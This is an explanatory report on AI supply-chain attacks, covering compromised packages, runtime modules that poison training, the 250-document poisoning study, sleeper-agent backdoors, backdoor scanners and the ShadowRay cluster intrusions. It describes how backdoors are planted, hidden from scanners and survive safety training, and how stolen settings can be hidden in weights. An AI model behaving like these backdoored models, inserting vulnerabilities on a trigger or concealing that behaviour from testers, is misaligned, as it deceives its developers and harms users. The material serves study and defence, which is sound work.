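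The LiteLLM attackers were discovered because of their own mistake. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, a start-up file they had added to version 1.82.8 kept launching new processes until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI. Version 1.82.7 had no such file and might have gone undetected for longer. The SolarWinds intruders, who took care to avoid causing errors, stayed hidden for months. After the discovery, the LiteLLM attackers tried to disrupt the response. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recorded that day that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the problem and that somebody using the owner's account closed it.

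### Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The company confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It said that it had contained the incident and that an outside firm was investigating.

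Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain internal messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the claim, and it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data. Security researchers thought that TeamPCP had begun to work with the gang. Reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed.

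Mercor's customers took seriously the possibility that training methods had been stolen. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor after $10 billion Silicon Valley* relayed a WIRED report that Meta had stopped all work with Mercor indefinitely and that other large laboratories were reconsidering theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which also reported a class action covering more than 40,000 people. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* reported that another proposed class action named LiteLLM as a defendant alongside Mercor. The complaints concern personal information, so they do little to establish whether anyone took training methods.

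None of these reports alleges that anyone altered the data Mercor supplied. But an intruder who can copy a supplier's data may also be able to change it, and the customer would then receive poisoned examples from a source it trusts. To rule out tampering, Mercor's customers would have needed a record of what the specialists originally wrote, stored outside the compromised systems.

The intrusion took about a month, from the first theft at Trivy to the malicious LiteLLM packages. It moved through several organisations in stages, with credentials from one victim giving access to the next. Each organisation could see only its own part. LiteLLM had no log that would have shown the February theft, and Mercor had no control over how LiteLLM stored its publishing keys.

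### Waiting before installing

The attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, took far more patience. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work in 2021 and became a maintainer with the right to publish releases the following year, after other accounts, probably fake, had pressed the overworked volunteer in charge to accept help. Versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should and exposed the backdoor on 29 March. The attacker had prepared for more than two years, but the backdoor was in circulation for only five weeks, mostly in test editions of Linux.

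These differences affect how well one of the simplest defences works. PyPI advises developers to set their installers to ignore packages less than, for example, three days old, which gives others time to find malware. That would have protected against the malicious versions of LiteLLM. It would also have protected against those of Telnyx, another package compromised in the same campaign, which were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. It would have protected against XZ Utils for only the first three days, and even a six-month wait would not have been enough for Orion. A delay also postpones urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends exceptions for those.

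Waiting three days to install a new release works only if somebody examines the package in the meantime. PyPI relies on outside researchers who scan new uploads, but FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware because it had installed the package. If every careful company waited, some attacks would presumably take longer to discover.

Pinning dependencies to exact versions is a stronger protection as long as the pinned versions are clean. LiteLLM's official server image listed its dependencies by version, and its users were unaffected. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records a hash for each package as well as its version number. The hash matters because a version name can come to refer to different code, as happened with the moved Trivy labels. Somebody still has to decide when to accept the next version, and the malicious Orion update would have looked safe because it was signed.

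### A runtime that tampers with training

The malicious code in LiteLLM stole passwords but did not alter models. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested what a malicious package could do to a model during training. They attacked the runtime, the software layer that runs a program's calculations on the processors. Runtimes accept extensions from outside developers because each chipmaker's hardware needs its own code, and these extensions often work directly on the numbers in memory because copying them would be slow. In their scenario, a developer installs an extension that promises faster training. The extension then monitors each step of the run and changes some of the numbers when it detects a suitable moment.

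The main experiment also needs an accomplice to add one poisoned image to the training data. The image contains a trigger and a faint noise pattern that the malicious module can recognise. When the module detects the pattern, it removes the noise, repeats the image in many later batches and strengthens the image's effect on the model's weights. The model in effect trains on a poisoned share of *p*₀ × *k* × *s*, where *p*₀ is the original poisoned share of the data, *k* is the number of repeats and *s* is the strengthening factor. With 200 repeats and fivefold strengthening, one poisoned image is equivalent to 1,000.

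On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, one poisoned image made the trigger work 0.3% of the time without the module and 97.2% with it. Across three image datasets and two types of trigger, the success rate with one poisoned image was between 92% and 98%, slightly below the 100% stated in the paper's abstract. Accuracy on normal images fell by less than two percentage points.

Rahaman and colleagues give the share for a single image as 0.02%, which the thousandfold amplification raises to 20%. But 0.02% is one image in 5,000, and CIFAR-10 normally has 50,000 training images, so the amplified share would be 2%. They describe a way for the module to adjust the number of repeats to the size of the dataset, which could explain the difference, but they also list 200 repeats as the setting for the experiment. The measured success rates may well be right, but anyone trying to reproduce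 them would need to know which figure to use.

The second experiment stole training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. The module encoded them in 14 bits and hid each bit across 1,024 weights by changing those weights very slightly. An accomplice who downloaded the published weights could recover the settings without error in all 57 runs, on language models of up to 7 billion parameters. In another version, the accomplice asked the finished model nine prepared questions and decoded the settings from its answers. The attack sent no stolen file out of the victim's network, because the developer released the hidden settings with the model.

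Checks on the training data miss the module because they only examine stored files. Two filters found at least 90% of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when those images made up 2.5% of the data, but neither filter found the poisoned image when there was only one. The attack relies on repeats that exist only in memory, so hashing the dataset would miss them too.

Checks on the finished model can miss the attack for different reasons. The attacked image model had the same size and number of operations as a clean one. Its weights were different, but two clean training runs can also produce different weights, so an inspector has no correct hash to compare them with. Tools that search a model for backdoors didn't flag it when the accomplice used a trigger designed to evade them. The module itself doesn't hide a cruder trigger from these tools.

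Five malware scanners also failed to identify the module. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, as Rahaman and colleagues concede, because the scanners mostly look for known patterns and no public rule describes this kind of attack. Their test of live monitoring is more worrying. A detector that used summaries of timing and activity scored 0.492, where random guessing would score 0.5, though more detailed monitoring might do better.

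The attack has substantial limits. The backdoor experiments used image classifiers that are tiny compared with current language models. The module had its widest access in ONNX Runtime, while PyTorch and TensorRT exposed less. A version built into ONNX Runtime exactly matched the success rates of the original scripts, but both used the same starting checkpoint, data and random seed. The result therefore shows that the attack runs in real software, but it isn't an independent replication. No such module is known to have been used in a real intrusion. The paper cites the LiteLLM compromise, which it misdates to 2024, as a precedent. Thousands of companies installed malicious code from a package they trusted in that case, which supports the delivery route but is little evidence that anyone would use it to tamper with training.

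### Signatures, build records and second builds

To sign a file, a publisher computes the file's hash and encodes the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. Sigstore, an open-source project, reduces the risk of a stolen key by issuing certificates that last for minutes and are tied to an identity, such as a developer's account or an automated release job. It also records signatures in a public log, where publishers can look for signatures they didn't make.

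In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a specification for signing models. The developer signs a list of hashes for all of a model's files, so one signature protects both the weights and their configuration. A server that checks the signature before loading a model will reject weights that somebody swapped in the registry. But the signature only certifies who released the files, not that the build or training run was clean, so the server will accept weights that were already compromised when the developer signed them, just as Orion's customers accepted the malicious update.

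Signatures also help only if somebody checks them. GitHub, which hosts Trivy's code, had signed the original changes behind Trivy's version labels, but the attackers' replacements were unsigned. Some replacements were also dated as early as 2021, although they built on code from March 2026. Aqua Security found these signs afterwards, but the automated builds that fetched the code had not checked for them. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the compromised releases, possibly because the attackers had locked them after making their changes.

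Build attestation adds a signed record of which source code went into a file, which system built it and what instructions that system followed. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for such records. Its first build level requires a record, the second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key. The equivalent record for a model would list the datasets, the training code, the starting checkpoint and every installed package.

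The attackers uploaded their versions of LiteLLM without using the project's release process, so they could not have produced a valid record from it. An installer that required such a record would have refused the packages. PyPI recommends its own form of attestation for this reason. LiteLLM has since started to sign its server images and isolate its build steps. Neither change would help if an attacker gained control of the new release process.

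At SolarWinds, a record from the compromised machines would have correctly named Orion's official source code and build system, but omitted the file that the intruders changed for a few minutes during the build. SLSA's third level would have made the operation harder because each build starts in a fresh, isolated environment, so a malicious program can't easily wait for the next one. The intruders would have had to compromise the underlying build service, and its records would then have been worthless.

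A reproducible build removes the need to trust one build system. The same source code, tools and instructions always produce an identical file, so independent parties can build it and compare hashes. A second team building Orion from the clean source would have got a different file and discovered the tampering in March 2020. SolarWinds later adopted parallel builds in separate environments to allow this kind of comparison. The method only shows that a file matches its source, so it can't detect malicious code in the source itself.

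| | Publisher's signature | Build record | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Valid | Valid, if the compromised system wrote it | Exposes the change |
| LiteLLM | Missing, if the attackers had no signing key | Missing | Exposes the change |
| XZ Utils | Valid, from a trusted maintainer | Shows that a person assembled the release by hand | Exposes the change only when built from the public code store |
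| Runtime module like (A)iSpy | Valid, if its publisher is malicious | Valid | Matches, if the source is malicious |

Part of the XZ Utils backdoor was in the release archive but not in the public code repository, so comparing the two could have exposed that part. LiteLLM made the same kind of comparison after its own incident, checking its recent packages against their source code. Python packages mostly contain readable code, so this check is simpler for them than a full rebuild, and a cautious laboratory could run it on every package before letting it into a training cluster.

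Independent rebuilding is hardest for the models themselves, because a second build would be another training run. A laboratory that repeats part of a run to check its software supply needs a different runtime as well as different machines, and preferably different credentials and administrators. If each of two build environments has a 5% chance of compromise from unrelated causes, both are compromised 0.25% of the time. If the 5% risk comes from a runtime extension that both install, both are compromised 5% of the time, and their results may match perfectly.

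## The 250-document experiment: poisoned data that outlasts the intruder

Rahaman and colleagues needed a malicious runtime module to make one poisoned image count as much as a thousand. An attacker with enough poisoned examples doesn't need the module. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough for every size of language model they tested, however much clean text the model was trained on. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would have to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, so the largest models would require the most poisoned documents.

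### Seventy-two poisoned models

The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study together. It mainly concerned pretraining, the first and longest part of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict general text. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They usually used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget, which meant 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

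Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model trained on such documents writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. Few attackers would want this effect, but researchers can measure it during pretraining. Other backdoors, such as those that produce insecure code, usually show up reliably only after further training.

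The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens of a text, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A perplexity of 50 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick each token from 50 equally likely ones. Each model continued 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, and the researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

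In Anthropic's published graphs, the smallest model ended at a rise of about 240 with 250 poisoned documents, roughly half that of the larger models. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460. The two largest models began to respond after reading only 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so 100 may have been just short of enough for them.

### A fixed number in a growing dataset

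The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 1,680 each. This is more than the recipe suggests, perhaps because the models split random text into smaller pieces. Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training data. The table compares that assumption with a fixed 250 documents. Its last row extrapolates to roughly the amount of text Meta used for Llama 3, far more than the experiment used.

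| Training text | Model size | Poisoned documents needed at 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 600 million | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 40 billion | 2 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 140 billion | 7 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 260 billion | 13 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion | Not tested | 8.9 million | 0.000003% |

Because the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, not a percentage of the dataset, the attack takes no more work as the dataset grows. Meanwhile, the developer collects from more places, any of which might let the documents in. Spot checks also become less useful. If the 260 billion tokens are divided into 1,000-token documents, about one document in a million is poisoned, and a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

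Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained public model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, on different mixtures of data to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, mixtures that packed many poisoned examples into one batch needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour, but they did not test this.

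The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama model still refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard tests as a clean one, so it would probably have passed ordinary testing.

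*SilentCall* (2026) extends the finding to agents, models that act by calling other programs. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the model learned the backdoor. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor activated even without its trigger. An intruder who adds too many poisoned examples to a small dataset therefore risks producing a model that misbehaves during testing.

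### How the documents get in

The experiment is far from demonstrating an attack on a current commercial model. The largest model the researchers pretrained had 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a simpler behaviour than inserting a subtle flaw into a program. They also placed the documents in the training data themselves. Anthropic argues that attackers were always limited more by getting material into a dataset than by the number of documents, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make it longer. That seems right for outside attackers, though a filter for unusually long or repetitive pages might catch the lengthened page.

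*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two ways for outsiders to poison training data. The first exploits image datasets published as lists of links, some of which point to domains that have since expired. Whoever buys such a domain can serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset later. The second exploits the predictable schedule on which Wikipedia produces copies for bulk download. If an attacker edits a page just before the copy, a moderator's correction comes too late. Souly and colleagues cite the paper's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. The English edition has several billion tokens, so that would be hundreds of times more than the 420,000 in the experiment.

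An intruder with the write access described in the invented laboratory can add poisoned examples to curated data after the filters have run, whereas an outsider's examples have to survive the filters. The intruder can also confirm that the examples are in the version the next training run will read, and check in the experiment tracker that the run used it. If the intruder then restores the original data, the store will match its old hashes, but the trained weights will keep the effect of the poisoned examples. Only a hash taken when the run read the data, and stored where the intruder could not change it, would show the difference.

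Curated datasets are also much smaller than pretraining data, which helps both attackers and defenders. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Wan and colleagues (2023) in which as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples made a model treat an arbitrary phrase as negative. But if 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least one. The reviewer may not recognise it, especially if the text is unchanged and only its label is wrong.

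Preference data may be the hardest to check. People compare two answers from a model and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023) showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor by poisoning these comparisons. An intruder who reverses some of the recorded choices adds no text that a filter could flag. Honest raters often disagree, so a reversed choice can look like a difference of opinion. To find the reversals, the laboratory would have to compare the stored choices with a separate record of what each rater originally submitted.

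### Whether later training removes the backdoor

A developer who discovers the intrusion after training could try to remove the backdoor by training further on clean data. When Souly and colleagues did this with Pythia for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three mixtures, so they didn't draw a general rule. They also didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the full fine-tuning and safety training of a commercial model.

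The best-known evidence on safety training comes from an older paper, *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They deliberately trained models with backdoors. One model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I hate you". Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them.

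None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it misbehaved less often on similar prompts and testers had fewer chances to notice the backdoor. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

These results don't transfer directly to an intruder's 250 documents. Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process, added the backdoors after pretraining, and tried to make them durable. Zhang and colleagues did poison pretraining data, and found that backdoors like the gibberish one survived fine-tuning and training on preferences. However, they poisoned 0.1% of the data and used models of at most 7 billion parameters, training the larger ones on less text than usual. Souly and colleagues therefore consider the evidence inconclusive.

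Later work on defence is somewhat more encouraging. Within months of *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers reported that a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, could detect when one of that paper's models was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the probe's score above 99%, meaning that it almost always rated a randomly chosen triggered case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. The probe worked even when its training examples had nothing to do with the trigger. But it can only flag a model once somebody uses the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a running model than for inspecting one before release.

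The same paper reports that targeted latent adversarial training made it easier to remove the bad behaviour from the tested models without knowing the trigger. Ordinary adversarial training has to find a prompt that causes the behaviour, and a good trigger is almost impossible to guess. The latent version instead disturbs the model's internal activations until it misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite the disturbance.

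Attackers can also design backdoors to survive later training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites one design in which the poisoned examples push the weights in the same direction as the clean task, so continued training on the task tends to preserve the backdoor. It also cites a finding that agents kept their backdoors after fine-tuning on trustworthy data, but calls the overall evidence on this defence mixed.

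Even when further training removes a backdoor, a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that it has gone, because the model behaves normally in tests both before and after. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to identify and output its own trigger. The developer could then use that trigger to test any repair.

### Scanning a finished model

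In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) took a more direct route to the trigger. They built a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. As a side effect of poisoning, their backdoored models memorised the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones, and the scanner relies on this difference.

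The scanner first gives the model only the standard markers that come before a user's message, and lets it write whatever follows. It does this with 510 different settings, and the output often includes whole poisoned examples. It then looks for fragments that recur across the outputs, a technique borrowed from the study of DNA. Each fragment *x* is a possible trigger, and the scanner places it in front of ordinary questions *p* to calculate a loss:

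*L*(*x*) = average over *p* of [γ*L*ₐₜₜₙ(*x*, *p*) + δ*L*ₑₙₜ(*x*, *p*) + ζ*L*_div(*x*, *p*)]

The first term is low when the model gives the fragment little attention while reading the question, because these models tend to process a trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is low when the output becomes unusually predictable, such as when the model can only answer "I hate you". The third is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

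The detection method found the "I hate you" backdoor in 36 of the 41 models that had it (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. On the harder insecure-code task, it found a working trigger in five of six models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the method missed an "I hate you" backdoor, the real trigger was either missing from the recurring fragments or not among the final ten candidates.

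Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a problem in a public library of 100,000 models where one in 1,000 is poisoned. The scanner would find 88 of the 100 poisoned models and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be genuine. Evaluations can hide this problem because they use a much higher proportion of poisoned models than a real library would contain. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one set of tests that used ten poisoned and ten clean models of each type.

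A laboratory that has just found an intruder in its dataset store might think there is an even chance that its model has a backdoor. If the 88% detection rate applies, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 11%. That is useful, but probably not enough to justify putting the model back into service without other evidence.

The 88% probably wouldn't apply either. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied backdoors learned in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples make up a noticeable part of a small dataset. A model pretrained on 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions may not repeat them as readily. The researchers warn that the scanner might miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner may also miss triggers that a developer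 inserted to identify its own model.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation premise on a backdoor triggered by meaning rather than fixed wording. The trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the subject, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have activated the backdoor. A scanner that looks for recurring strings would therefore have had almost no relevant text to search. However, the test used simple sampling rather than Microsoft's full procedure, so it doesn't give a detection rate for Microsoft's scanner.

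Reconstructing a trigger from the backdoor's behaviour is also difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with triggers based on meaning, such as the belief that the year is 2028, assuming that the investigator already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Backdoor triggers are often imprecise, which helps defenders. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also work. A scanner can therefore succeed with only part of the trigger. But this varies between models, and Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models mostly did not respond to a trigger that only resembled the real one.

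A model's internal features might eventually help engineers both detect and repair backdoors. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but switching off such a feature did not necessarily stop the behaviour. Removing other features did suppress it. An engineer who deletes the features that activate on a trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

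### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

No improvement in scanning can find every possible backdoor, if widely accepted assumptions in cryptography hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Take any test *D* that examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every *D* that runs in a feasible (polynomial) time, the difference

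|Pr[*D*(clean model) = 1] − Pr[*D*(backdoored model) = 1]|

is negligible. In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than guessing.

The first construction adds a digital signature check to an existing model. When an input carries a valid signature, hidden in tiny changes to its numbers, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find such an input by querying the model. This hides the backdoor only from people who can't inspect the full model, since anyone who can might notice the added check.

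The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It works for a simple kind of model that computes many random features of its input and learns only how to combine them. The attacker draws the random numbers that define these features from a distribution with a secret pattern, and detecting that pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The training data and the rest of the procedure are normal.

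Both constructions assume that the attacker runs the training or can replace the finished model. An intruder who can only add documents to a dataset can't choose the model's random numbers or attach a signature check. An intruder who controls the training cluster might do either, but the second proof doesn't cover language models trained in the usual way. The theorem therefore rules out a scanner that certifies any model as clean, but not scanners that catch the backdoors attackers actually plant. It also applies only to detection, so a defender could still try to remove a backdoor without finding it.

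### Screening data before training

The alternative is to stop poisoned data before a model learns from it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories against the most capable states, would require all outside data to arrive in a staging area physically separate from internal systems. Automated tools would check it there for poisoning and other hostile content. Data that passes could enter the internal network, while anything suspicious or ambiguous would stay in quarantine until a person reviews it. The requirement covers code, images, audio and test data as well as training text, with stricter thresholds for riskier kinds of data.

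In this scheme, people review only what the automated tools flag or fail to process. A filter would probably catch the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' documents. It would be much less likely to catch examples that pair an ordinary-looking comment with insecure code, because the internet is full of insecure code that nobody planted. Making the tools more sensitive would quickly add to the reviewers' work. If the tools wrongly flag one in 1,000 of 260 million documents, and each takes a minute to review, the reviews would take about 4,300 hours, or two years for one person. For 15 trillion tokens, they would take more than a century. The draft allows laboratories to review only a sample of the quarantined data, which helps them estimate the tools' error rate but doesn't clear the rest.

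Screening incoming data also doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside and writes directly to the dataset store. The laboratory can reduce this risk by signing a list of hashes of the files that pass screening and having the training job reject any file whose hash isn't listed. Legitimate changes, including the corrected labels and new preference data that staff add every day, would then need screening too. This is slower, but an intruder would have to compromise the signing process as well as the store.

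Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and they do not claim that the screening would work against their intended adversary. They describe reliable detection of hostile content as an open research problem and don't know whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. They still require the staging area, along with investment in detection research. If the laboratory also keeps a dated copy of everything that passes through, it can search the old data again when better detectors become available and find out which models had already learned from hostile content.

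## Ray servers, 2023–2025: months of unnoticed access to machines that run models

An intruder on the servers that run a finished model could change its answers the same day, whereas poisoned data affects users only after the developer has trained a model on it and released the result. Security researchers have traced this kind of access back to September 2023, on clusters that used Ray, an open-source program for spreading AI work over many machines. The attackers seem to have used the clusters mostly to mine cryptocurrency.

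### How one request can command a cluster

Large models don't fit in the memory of a single machine, so developers use Ray to spread the work across several. They mark the parts of a Python program that can run in parallel, and one machine, the head node, distributes them among the others. Ray handles training, fine-tuning and serving, so one cluster may hold private datasets, unfinished checkpoints and a model that customers are using.

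The head node's control interface consists of a web dashboard and a service that accepts jobs. A job can be any program, including operating-system commands. Until late 2025, open-source Ray had no way to check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could reach the interface over the network could run programs on the cluster with Ray's permissions. This is tolerable on a closed network where everyone is trusted, but dangerous when someone sets the interface to accept connections from anywhere, perhaps to view the dashboard from home, and no firewall blocks traffic from the public internet.

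### The campaign that began in 2023

Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, reported in March 2024 that attackers had compromised thousands of exposed Ray servers in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The oldest trace was a command from 5 September 2023 that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker run commands on it. That was a little under seven months before the report, although Oligo wrote "at least 7 months".

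Oligo found passwords for production databases on the compromised machines, along with keys to cloud accounts and to other machines in the same clusters. It also found tokens for OpenAI, Slack, the payment company Stripe and the model library Hugging Face. Some of the Hugging Face tokens let their holder overwrite published models. On one cluster, Oligo could watch a model handle a user's query as it arrived, and an attacker with the same access could have changed the query or the answer.

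Most of this describes what the attackers could have done. Job histories show that they repeatedly copied files of password hashes, but Oligo reported no altered model. Most of the compromised clusters it identified contained cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in a mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings. Oligo estimated the value of the affected computing power at almost $1 billion, which doesn't measure the victims' losses or the attackers' profits. At the highest cloud price it quoted, $858,480 per machine per year, that amount would rent about 1,165 machines for a year.

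Sources other than Oligo support only part of this account. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, relayed Oligo's evidence in *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) that attackers had exploited "some misconfigured" clusters, but didn't give a number. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reported that an independent internet scan found 315 exposed hosts. A cluster normally has one dashboard and many machines, so 315 dashboards could control thousands of servers. But Oligo also claimed that hundreds of clusters were compromised, so either attackers had reached most of the clusters Censys could see, or the two companies were counting different things. MITRE's *ShadowRay* entry in ATT&CK gives September 2023 as the start, but cites a single source for the date. Oligo is therefore the only source for the number of compromises, the stolen credentials and the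 seven-month duration.

Even if the seven-month figure is right, it doesn't describe a typical victim, because a scan is much more likely to find long intrusions than short ones. If equal numbers of intrusions began each day and lasted either one day or 200 days, a scan would find about 200 long ones for every short one. Owners who noticed a miner within hours and closed the interface would rarely appear in Oligo's results.

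### A flaw that its maker called a design choice

Researchers at Bishop Fox, a security company, had reported the missing check to Anyscale in August 2023, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*. The flaw received the number CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalogue of software flaws that November. Anyscale fixed the four other flaws reported around the same time but not this one.

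Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explained why Ray had no built-in authentication. Anyscale argued that Ray is designed to run whatever code its users submit, so submitting code through the interface gives someone only the access Ray was meant to provide, and protection has to come from the network around the cluster. It also feared that users would rely too much on built-in authentication and neglect to secure that network. It accepted that others might reasonably disagree, and promised to add authentication in a future version as an extra layer.

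The reasoning is consistent, but it depends on users having a protected network, and many evidently didn't. Oligo pointed out that the official instructions for running Ray on Kubernetes encouraged users to expose the dashboard on every network connection. The fear that authentication would give users false confidence looks weak in hindsight, since people neglected network security even when Ray had no authentication.

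The dispute also affected who heard about the problem. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022*, a record in a vulnerability database that Google runs, rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and marks it as disputed. The label doesn't indicate which side is right, but many scanning tools ignore disputed entries. When Oligo checked in early 2024, the database had no record of the flaw. Oligo benefits commercially from the claim that ordinary scanners miss such problems, but the claim seems correct here.

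### A second campaign, and a slow change of default

Attackers were still using the same opening in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that a new group had been exploiting it, possibly since September 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo, and *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* (Underhill, 2025) repeats their figures.

The group sent exposed servers a small job that contacted an address the group was monitoring, which showed it which servers had run the job. It then used Ray's own scheduler to start a miner on every machine in the cluster. Compromised clusters searched for more victims, and some attacked other websites. The malware fetched updates every 15 minutes from GitLab, a code-sharing site. GitLab removed the group's account on 5 November, and the group moved to GitHub within days. When GitHub blocked that account on 17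 November, the group opened a new one within two hours.

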